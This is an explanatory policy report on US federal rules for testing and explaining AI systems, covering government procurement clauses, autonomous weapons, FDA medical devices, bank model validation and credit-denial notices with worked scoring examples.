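Calling a contract requirement a condition of payment would help the government in a False Claims Act case but wouldn't decide it. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that such a label is relevant to whether a requirement is material, but not conclusive. If officials knew about a breach and kept paying, that is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. The government would also have to prove that the vendor made a false or misleading claim. That would be straightforward if the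 vendor invented its bias-test results, but much harder if it merely described its model as neutral.

### How would anyone measure neutrality?

Truth-seeking is the easier principle to test. Testers could mix factual questions that have settled answers with questions that nobody can yet answer confidently. They would count wrong answers to the first kind and answers that express false certainty to the second.

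OMB mentions pairs of prompts on political topics as a way to test neutrality. A tester might ask for one speech supporting gun control and another opposing it, then check whether the model refuses either request or fills one speech with caveats. Even this simple test needs many prompts. Suppose a model treats both sides alike in 180 of 200 pairs, refuses only the conservative request in 14 and only the progressive one in six. That split is weak evidence of bias, because if the model had no lean and each one-sided refusal were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 12% of the time.

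More prompts would fix the statistics, but the harder problem is that equal treatment suits opinions better than facts. If one party is right about last year's crime figures and the other is wrong, a truthful model has to treat their claims differently. Someone must first decide which disputes are factual, and the order makes this harder because its description of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are both subjects of research. A model that accurately summarised the findings would satisfy the first principle, but an official might still think it violated the second.

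Compliance with the ban on "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments is also hard to test, because a model's outputs can show that it leans one way but not whether its developer meant it to.

Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law specialist at George Washington University, who calls the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias but objects to testing them for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase in GSA's new clause, because people disagree about what is ideological. McSherry worries that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors whose output they dislike.

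### The General Services Administration's clause

GSA released its first draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), on 6 March 2026. It was meant for the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies order from. According to Baker Botts, companies on the schedule would have had 60 days to accept the clause or lose their place.

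The draft gave the government a licence to use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose", and barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". It did not require vendors to retrain their models, so refusals learned in training could have stayed, and Baker Botts went a little too far in reading the draft as a ban on safety restrictions. But the rule against refusals could have applied to the filters that developers put around a model, which are a common way to fix flaws found by red-teaming. A vendor might then have had to test for dangerous outputs without being free to block them.

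After the first draft drew objections, GSA extended the comment period to 3 April, as GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported. GSA published a revised draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that GSA had pulled back from the broad licence and would give vendors written notice and a chance to fix problems before ending a contract for cause.

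Vendors still had complaints. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, and Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, lists Microsoft and Nvidia among the other critics. Much of the argument was about open models. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called it unworkable to pass the clause's duties down to developers of open-weight models, who may have no contract with the company selling to the government. Nvidia argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

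GSA largely accepted that argument. Under the final clause, announced on 28 September, duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes several other changes:

| | First draft, March 2026 | Final clause, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems supplied or used under the contract | LLM products supplied to the government, but generally not a contractor's internal tools |
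| Truth and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Government tests | Automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors | Much the same |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system after termination | Vendor pays reasonable costs | Vendor's liability capped at 25% of the order |

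The vendor must also warn the government within seven days of a material change that makes outputs more biased, weakens safeguards, or reduces performance or truthfulness. A vendor has to test its new versions to give that warning reliably. This may be the clause's most useful testing duty in practice, although it doesn't specify how thorough the tests must be.

GSA removed the list of "Unbiased AI Principles," but the government can still ask how a vendor tests for them. GSA could not drop the principles altogether while the executive order stands. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expects the shorter version to do much less harm, but told FedScoop that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret it broadly.

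GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its purchasing regulations that covers a whole group of contracts. This let it skip formal rulemaking for now. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, had to use it in new contracts from 19 October, and may also add it to existing ones. Wiley Rein's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) gives 6 November as the planned date for adding the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule. The clause remains policy until GSA rescinds it or replaces it through rulemaking. GSA has set no dates for that rulemaking.

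### How far buying power reaches

In its dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the government used its buying power to try to remove a developer's limits on its model, not to demand more testing. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* traces the dispute to an ultimatum that Anthropic let the military use its model for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused, the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can also keep its products out of other firms' defence work. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one, accepting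 that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing on 13 October. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Federal contracts don't directly bind a company that sells nothing to the government, such as the maker of a companion app for teenagers. A vendor owes these duties only for what it sells under the contract, so it could configure a chatbot carefully for federal staff and sell a less tested version to schools. Developers often sell the same underlying model to everyone, so other customers may benefit from a federal test, but only if the developer fixes the flaw for them too. Contract duties also don't cover a model that a developer uses internally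 and never offers for sale.

The memos also leave out some of the government's own AI. Neither applies to national security systems, and M-25-22 also exempts the intelligence agencies. M-26-04 doesn't require agencies to apply its terms to models they get under a free, open-source licence, though they should check such models before use. M-25-22 excludes common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. GSA's clause, by contrast, covers document and productivity tools if an LLM is a material feature and handles government data.

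## What testing is required for weapons, medical devices and bank models?

The military must test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions before using them, and companies must usually satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling AI that diagnoses disease. Bank regulators only advise banks to test the models behind their lending and risk decisions, but they can put strong pressure on banks to follow this advice. All three sets of rules are older than today's chatbots, and they apply to AI because of what it is used for.

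### Autonomous weapons

The main rule for weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further help from an operator once switched on, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has chosen. The directive is an internal order that binds everyone in the department, but the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

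#### What the military must test

If the Army wants a drone that circles over an area and attacks any tank it recognises, engineers must check that the software meets its specification and does its intended job. The drone then goes through developmental testing, while engineers are still working on the design, and operational testing, in realistic battle conditions.

The tests must show that the drone works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". That amounts to red-teaming, although the directive doesn't use the term. Testers might jam the drone's navigation, set out decoys or park farm machinery among the tanks. They must also look for unexpected behaviour, try to hack the drone, and confirm that the Army can quickly reprogram it with new data. If the drone can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off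 or ask an operator for input. After an update, the Army must check that critical safety features still work.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", since eliminating the risk entirely would mean never firing the weapon. Even a modest target is hard to prove. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, far more than most missile programmes could afford. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from simulation, which is reliable only if it models the enemy accurately.

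The 2023 version of the directive requires testing to provide only "sufficient confidence" that weapons work properly, whereas the 2012 version required testing to "ensure" it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security calls this a softer requirement in an annotated text the center published in 2023. It is also more realistic, since no finite number of tests can guarantee how a weapon will perform in battle.

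The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled systems. A guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) recommends adversarial testing, continuous testing and heavy use of simulation during development.

#### Who approves the weapon

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the department's research chief for the first and its acquisition chief for the second. They check the test plans at the first review and the test results at the second, along with a legal review.

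Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review but still need testing, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons or mines. It also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so software that only suggests targets to an officer probably falls outside it.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on how the military intends to use it, which can differ from what the weapon can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are used as semi-autonomous ones purely because of doctrine and policy. Commanders need senior approval to use such a weapon in its autonomous mode, but that rule may be the only thing preventing them from doing so.

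The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the waiver clause does not cover the testing requirements, which are in a separate section. Section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 now requires the department to send the defence committees an unclassified notice within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must identify the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last.

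The public knows very little about how the review has worked. Breaking Defense examined an earlier Pentagon statement suggesting that no weapon had ever had to go through it, which would mean that either none had qualified or all that did had received waivers. Later statements were more ambiguous. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons. Congress may know more, because a 2024 law requires annual reports to its defence committees until the end of 2029.

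#### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

In October 2024 Biden signed NSM-25, a national security memorandum on AI. It directed the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of frontier models. A companion framework banned some military and intelligence uses of AI and required risk assessments and testing for others. The memorandum applied mainly to the government, according to the summary in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*.

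Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (White House, 2026), calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

NSPM-11 keeps a general duty to test. National security agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions", so a drone designed for deserts should still work acceptably in snow. Officials had until 3 September to write a policy for AI in national security systems that was consistent, as far as appropriate, with M-25-21, the budget office's memo for civilian agencies. They had another month to submit standard testing methods to the White House. NSPM-11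 calls for publishing those methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum was no "dramatic break" and emphasised the right things about testing. The privacy group EPIC disagrees. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 pays lip service to civil liberties and gives agencies little guidance on how to protect them. Both can be right, because the new text is fairly strong on whether a system works but lacks the old framework's list of forbidden uses.

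NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed review cycle before. Three months after the deadline, the January 2023 text still appears to be the newest public version.

Democratic senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine veteran, worried about what a quick rewrite of the autonomous weapons policy might cut. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if it compressed testing. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) lists his main fears as friendly fire, civilian deaths, and host countries closing their bases to American forces after an accident. Gallego added that the possibility of base closures would give an enemy a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon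 into causing the accident. This is a good argument for adversarial testing, because ordinary reliability tests wouldn't reveal that weakness.

#### Speed against testing

The department's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, by contrast, prioritises speed. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Hegseth's view that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The strategy aims to give the military the newest models within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, which could include much of the department's own testing policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that vendors also had to accept "any lawful use" of their models, the demand that led to the dispute with Anthropic.

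Congress had asked for something slower in the 2026 defence act, passed a few weeks earlier. Its main AI provisions on testing are:

- **Section 1533.** A team from across the department must write a standard way to assess AI models, including testing procedures and performance standards, by June 2027. The department must assess its major AI systems by January 2028.
- **Section 1535.** A committee of senior officials must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 on how to evaluate and govern much more advanced AI, including systems that approach general human ability.
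- **Section 1513.** The department must write security standards for AI, covering threats such as poisoned training data, and apply them to contractors.

None of these sections sets a performance threshold. Basumallik and colleagues think that is understandable, since a number written into law would soon be out of date, but they see a problem with the pace. A model that reached troops in early 2026 might wait two years for its assessment, by which time the department could have replaced it several times. The assessment deadline also covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, so it would not apply to a powerful planning tool used by 40 people at one headquarters. The section 1535 committee was due to be set up by 1 April, but as of 30 June nothing public showed whether it existed.

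#### The cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because the armed services had an interest in seeing their own weapons pass tests. By statute, a major weapons programme can't go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing. The services run the tests, and the office approves the plans beforehand and then reports on the results. Under Directive 3000.09, the office also oversees standards for realistic testing of autonomous weapons.

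In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. The official reasons were that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year and get new weapons to troops faster.

Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes properly. The official case is weaker because Congress left the office's statutory duties unchanged, and the office had taken on more AI work when it issued Manual 5000.101 less than six months earlier. With half the staff, it will probably have to examine fewer programmes or examine each less closely. The public may not find out which, because many of the results are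 classified.

### Medical devices

Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, with some exceptions. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bans the sale of most such software until the FDA has reviewed it. By mid-2025 the agency's public list had more than 1,200 AI devices, most of them for reading medical images.

Nearly all of them reached the market through a route called 510(k), named after a section of the act, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. A company with software that flags strokes on brain scans might run it on several hundred scans it had not used in training, compare the answers with those of expert radiologists, and show that it does about as well as an older product. The company often doesn't need to test the software on new patients. Novel devices of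 low or moderate risk take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need full approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

#### What is law and what is advice

The statute requires the review and the comparison with an older device. Regulations require most device makers to validate their designs and, for some products, to run particular tests. For example, makers of software that screens for diabetic eye disease must measure how often it catches the disease and how often it raises a false alarm. But no general law sets a minimum accuracy for medical AI or requires separate results for each group of patients.

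In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance recommending test data that represent the patients who will use the device, with results broken down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and type of scanner. A company may choose another method, but it then has to persuade a reviewer who can refuse clearance, so the FDA's advice carries more weight than NIST's.

Breaking down the results by patient group can show how little a company knows about a particular group. Suppose the stroke software catches 380 of 400 strokes, or 95%, including 18 of the 20 in patients under 40. Its measured success rate in the younger patients is 90%, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. A doctor in a clinic for young adults would want to know that before relying on the software.

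The FDA also narrowed its enforcement in January 2026, when it revised its guidance on software that advises clinicians. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against some products that give a doctor a single recommendation, provided the doctor can review the basis for it. The change affects only enforcement, so a later FDA could reverse it without Congress.

#### Updates under an agreed plan

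A maker normally needs a new FDA review before making a significant change to a medical device. This rule suits hip implants better than software that improves through retraining, so in December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to clear a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can later make the changes in the plan without another submission.

The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI, made final in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan describe the changes the company expects to make, explain how it will carry out and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The stroke company might plan to retrain its software on images from new scanners. The plan could require the new version to catch at least 95% of strokes on a fresh set of scans, with no large drop for any group of patients. If the retrained software caught only 93%, the company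 couldn't release it under the plan. The company also couldn't use the plan to start detecting brain tumours, because that would be a new use.

This is one of the few places in federal policy where a developer and an agency agree on a pass mark before testing. The weakness is that the developer runs the test itself, and the FDA may not look at the results until an inspection or a complaint.

#### Recalls and missing test data

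*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (about 6%). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The paper links these early recalls to a lack of clinical validation, which the 510(k) route often doesn't require.

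A 6% recall rate isn't alarming in itself, because a recall can be just a software patch. The eventual rate may be higher, since newer devices had had little time to fail. The early timing of the recalls matters more, because it suggests that ordinary use was revealing flaws that a better test might have caught.

The public also sees little of the evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries for 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. About 47% of the summaries omitted the study design, 53% omitted the size of the training sample, and 95.5% omitted demographic information. The FDA's reviewers may have seen much more, since companies submit long confidential files, but a hospital choosing between two products has only the summary and whatever the seller will tell it.

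Makers usually recall faulty devices voluntarily. The FDA can order a recall if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. It can also seek fines, or go to court to seize products or stop sales.

### Bank models

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to spot money laundering and to estimate how much they could lose in a crisis. From April 2011, the main federal guidance on testing these models was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. It advised banks to have each model validated by people who had not built it and did not depend on it, and to review models at least once a year.

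The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists several other documents that went at the same time, including a 2021 statement on money-laundering models and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes three kinds of check. For a model that predicts which borrowers will default, they would work like this:

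1. **Conceptual soundness.** Someone examines the design, the data and the assumptions. A model built only on loans from years of low unemployment might fail in a recession.
2. **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares predictions with events. If the model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 4% did, the bank may need to recalibrate or rebuild it.
3. **Monitoring.** The bank keeps checking as its customers, products and markets change.

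All of this should involve "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. A risk analyst who can find an error but can't stop the lending department from using the model wouldn't be influential enough. A bank should also validate models it buys, even when the seller keeps the code secret.

The 2026 guidance is less demanding than its predecessor. Regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It puts the quality of a review above the reviewers' place in the organisation, and lets each bank decide how often to conduct reviews. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, if the bank limits or closely monitors that use. There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, because a yearly review of a trivial model wastes effort. But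 a lending department with a sales target could interpret "urgent business need" too broadly.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a machine-learning model that scores loan applications but not a chatbot that explains the bank's mortgages to customers. Banks are still responsible for choosing suitable controls. *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* (Leung, 2026) reports that the agencies plan a separate request for information on AI.

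#### Why banks follow advice they may ignore

The new guidance says that it sets no enforceable standards and that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism". But a footnote says regulators may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. Congress has given them statutory power to issue orders and impose fines over such practices.

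Banks also have to keep dealing with their examiners, some of whom work with the largest banks all year. An examiner who finds a dangerous model can write a confidential finding with a deadline for fixing it, or help lower the bank's rating, which can hold up a merger. Few banks want to go to court against their regulator over whether a document was binding.

Guidance can change banks' behaviour when the agencies that issue it also inspect and rate the banks, though the risk may move elsewhere. In 2013 the agencies issued guidance against some loans to heavily indebted companies. *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2017) found that banks cut this lending, but mainly after regulators clarified the guidance in 2014. Some of the business moved to lenders that the guidance didn't cover.

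The 2026 wording probably weakens this pressure. An examiner can no longer object just because a bank skipped a step in the guidance, and must tie the omission to a real danger. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve had already told its examiners to focus on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. Examiners may now not object to an untested model until the bank starts losing money.

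### Why frontier models fall between these rules

| | Autonomous weapons | Medical AI | Bank models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets tested | Performance in realistic combat, including enemy interference | Safety and performance for a stated medical use | Design, predictions and performance over time |
| Who runs the tests | The armed services | The manufacturer | The bank or an outside firm |
| Who checks | Senior officials and the operational test office | The FDA | Independent reviewers in or outside the bank, then examiners |
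| If it fails | No approval to develop or use it, unless waived | No clearance; later a recall or court action | The bank fixes or limits it; regulators may step in |
| Main legal basis | Department directive, plus statutes for major programmes | Statute and regulations, with detailed guidance | Guidance, backed by a statute on unsafe practices |

The testing rules for weapons, medical devices and bank models each start from a particular use, so testers can check whether a drone can distinguish tanks from tractors or whether software detects strokes. A frontier model has no single use, and the same one might summarise a patient's notes, draft a bank's emails and plan a supply route. Possibly none of these uses would trigger the rules.

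For the FDA, whether a chatbot is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. A chatbot isn't a device just because millions of people ask it about their rashes, but a developer that sold the same model as a tool for diagnosing skin cancer would need the FDA's permission. Testing that version would show how well it recognises skin cancer, not whether it could help someone break into a power company.

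The agencies that check weapons, medical devices and bank models also have power that the government lacks over AI developers in general. The Pentagon can refuse to field its own weapons, the FDA controls entry to the medical device market, and bank regulators supervise institutions that need a charter or deposit insurance. CAISI can test a frontier model only if the developer agrees. Congress could give an agency similar power over frontier models, but it would first have to decide which dangers the agency should test for and how much risk to accept.

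## When must a person be told why an algorithm decided against them?

Federal law requires private companies to give reasons for some decisions, mainly when a lender refuses credit or a health plan refuses to pay for care. These duties apply whether a person or a program made the decision. An employer can usually reject an applicant without explanation. Almost no federal rule requires a private company to reveal that it used AI.

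### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The broadest federal statement on the subject is the "notice and explanation" principle in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). It calls for people to be told that an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to a result that affects them. The principle covers loans, jobs, housing, benefits and medical care. It also calls for explanations to be valid, meaning that they reflect the factors that produced the decision.

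Companies could ignore the Blueprint, which its own disclaimer calls "non-binding" and not US government policy. The launch statement, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022), presented it as a guide for people who design and deploy automated systems. The White House archive now labels the statement as historical material. In 2024 the budget office made part of the principle a duty for federal agencies, but it dropped that duty a year later.

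### Reasons for refusing credit

Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976, long before AI was a policy concern, to require lenders to explain refusals. According to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, people should learn, for example, that a lender refused them because they had just changed jobs or were already over-extended, so that they can correct a mistake or improve their finances. Congress also expected the requirement to make it harder for lenders to discriminate.

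Under the act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2021), a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. An applicant who suffers "adverse action" is entitled to a statement of reasons. Adverse action includes refusing a loan, closing an account and refusing to raise a credit limit. The lender may send the reasons at once or tell the applicant how to request them. Businesses that apply for credit have similar rights, though the rules are looser for larger firms.

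*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) regulation under the act, requires a lender's reasons for deciding against an applicant to be specific and to be the principal ones. The lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

The bureau's official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several rules for scoring systems:

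- The reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one.
- The lender must give the real reason even if its connection to repaying a loan is unclear. The bureau's example is the age of a car.
- If one factor triggers an automatic refusal, such as a bankruptcy, the lender must name it.
- If software scores an application and a person then reviews it, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score was inconclusive and a refusal followed the review, they must come from both.

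The regulation doesn't require a specific number of reasons, but the bureau thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

If a lender breaks these rules, applicants can sue for their losses, plus punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case. State attorneys general, bank regulators and the Federal Trade Commission can also enforce the rules against various lenders.

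#### Notices about the data

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds a second set of duties when a decision is based even partly on a consumer report, such as a credit history bought from a reporting agency. The lender must give the agency's name and contact details, and state that the agency did not make the decision and can't explain it (U.S. Code). It must also tell applicants that they have the right to get a free copy of the report and to dispute errors in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries.

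These key factors explain the credit score, but ECOA requires reasons for the refusal, so listing the factors isn't always enough. A lender might refuse an applicant with a mediocre credit score because its own model counted their unstable income against them. A letter that gave only the factors behind the credit score would leave out the unstable income.

The source of the data also changes what the applicant learns. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rent records. If a lender buys them from a reporting company, it must name that company in the refusal. If it gets them from the landlord, it only has to tell the applicant that they have a right to ask what kind of information it used. If the applicant supplied them, the FCRA requires no notice. In all three cases, if rent was a reason for the refusal, ECOA requires the lender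 to say so.

FCRA's notice requirement applies more widely than ECOA's, because it also covers employers, landlords and insurers. But it is harder for individuals to enforce, because most courts have held that a 2003 amendment ended people's right to sue over a missing FCRA notice, leaving enforcement to government agencies.

### The two circulars on complex algorithms

Modern lending models can combine hundreds of inputs in ways even their makers struggle to describe. In 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was fairly relaxed about this. regreport.info's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020) describes a blog post in which the bureau acknowledged regulatory uncertainty but found the existing rules had "built-in flexibility" for AI.

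Two years later, under new leadership, the CFPB took a stricter position. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for an adverse decision. A lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. The circular doesn't ban complex models, but it makes lenders responsible for explaining them.

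Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender using the bureau's standard checklist of common reasons can't tick the nearest one if it isn't the true reason. If a model marks someone down for their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague in the bureau's view, even if the lender thought the profession predicted low income. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably need to give the type of shop or its location, since "purchasing history" would tell the customer very little.

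#### What the withdrawal changed

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal was not necessarily final, because the bureau was still reviewing which documents to keep.

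The withdrawal did not change lenders' legal duties. The withdrawal notice, CFPB (2025), describes such guidance as non-binding, and the 2023 circular says that circulars impose no legal requirements on anyone outside the agency. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, neither of which exempts algorithms. The circular's warning against ticking the nearest reason is a quotation from the regulation's appendix.

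As early as 1983, in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.*, a federal appeals court held that a car lender's explanation to an applicant was inadequate because it said only that the applicant's credit references were insufficient, not what the lender had found wrong with them.

The withdrawal removed the bureau's applied examples. A lender that refuses someone because of their profession could now argue that "insufficient projected income" is specific enough, and no current bureau document rejects that exact phrase. That argument would still be risky, because the commentary requires reasons that accurately describe the factors scored. The larger effect is probably on enforcement. In April 2025 the bureau told its staff to halve the number of examinations, so it is less likely to challenge a lender that sends vague letters.

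### A worked example

Suppose a lender's approved applicants average 640 points, the cut-off is 620, and one applicant scores 580. Relative to the average approved applicant, this person loses 35 points for card use (the share of their card limits that they have borrowed), 20 for a missed payment and 10 for a short credit history. Their income adds 5:

640 − 35 − 20 − 10 + 5 = 580.

The notice would give card use, the missed payment and the short history as reasons. Income can't appear because it helped.

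The bureau's sample form, which CustomsMobile reproduces, has boxes for delinquent obligations and limited credit experience, which closely match the second and third reasons, but it has no close match for card use. The nearest box, "excessive obligations in relation to income", would be wrong because the model compared the applicant's borrowing with their card limits and counted their income in their favor. The lender should therefore write in the reason under "other".

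An applicant who read this letter might sensibly try to fix the biggest problem first, but bringing card use to the average would raise the score only to 615, and the lender would still refuse. Fixing the missed payment as well would raise it to 635, and fixing the short history instead would raise it to 625. The lender doesn't have to tell the applicant any of this, because the law requires it to explain the refusal but not to describe what would lead to an approval.

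#### The choice of comparison

The points also depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Under the commentary, the lender may compare the applicant with those who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with all applicants. It may use another comparison, such as with the average approved applicant, only if the results are substantially similar.

It might not. Suppose that applicants who barely pass average 620, and that they are 20 points below the approved average because they lose 10 for card use and 10 for short histories. The comparison then looks like this:

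| Factor | Against the average approved applicant | Against applicants who barely pass |
|---|---|---|
| Card use | −35 | −25 |
| Missed payment | −20 | −20 |
| Short history | −10 | 0 |
| Income | +5 | +5 |
| Total | −60 | −40 |

In the second comparison, the short history is no longer a reason, because people who barely pass have equally short histories. The applicant and the model are the same in both columns.

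#### When factors interact

So far, each factor has had a fixed number of points, as in traditional scorecards. The commentary assumes this when it refers to an applicant's score for each factor. In many machine-learning models, however, the effect of one factor depends on the values of other factors.

Suppose high card use alone lowers this applicant's score by 20 points, and a missed payment alone lowers it by 5. Together they lower it by 55, because the model subtracts another 30 for the combination, which it treats as a sign of serious trouble. How much of the 55 is due to card use?

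A common answer is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that adds the factors in every possible order and averages each factor's effect. Card use lowers the score by 20 if it is added first and by 50 if it is added after the missed payment, for an average of 35. The missed payment lowers the score by 5 if it is added first and by 35 if it is added second, for an average of 20. These averages match the figures in the original example, so the lender would send the same letter.

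The best course for the applicant is different, though. Reducing card use to the average now removes both its own 20 points and the extra 30, which raises the score to 630, enough for approval. In the simple model, the same change raised the score only to 615. The figures of 35 and 20 divide the blame fairly, but they are a poor guide to how the score would change if only one factor changed.

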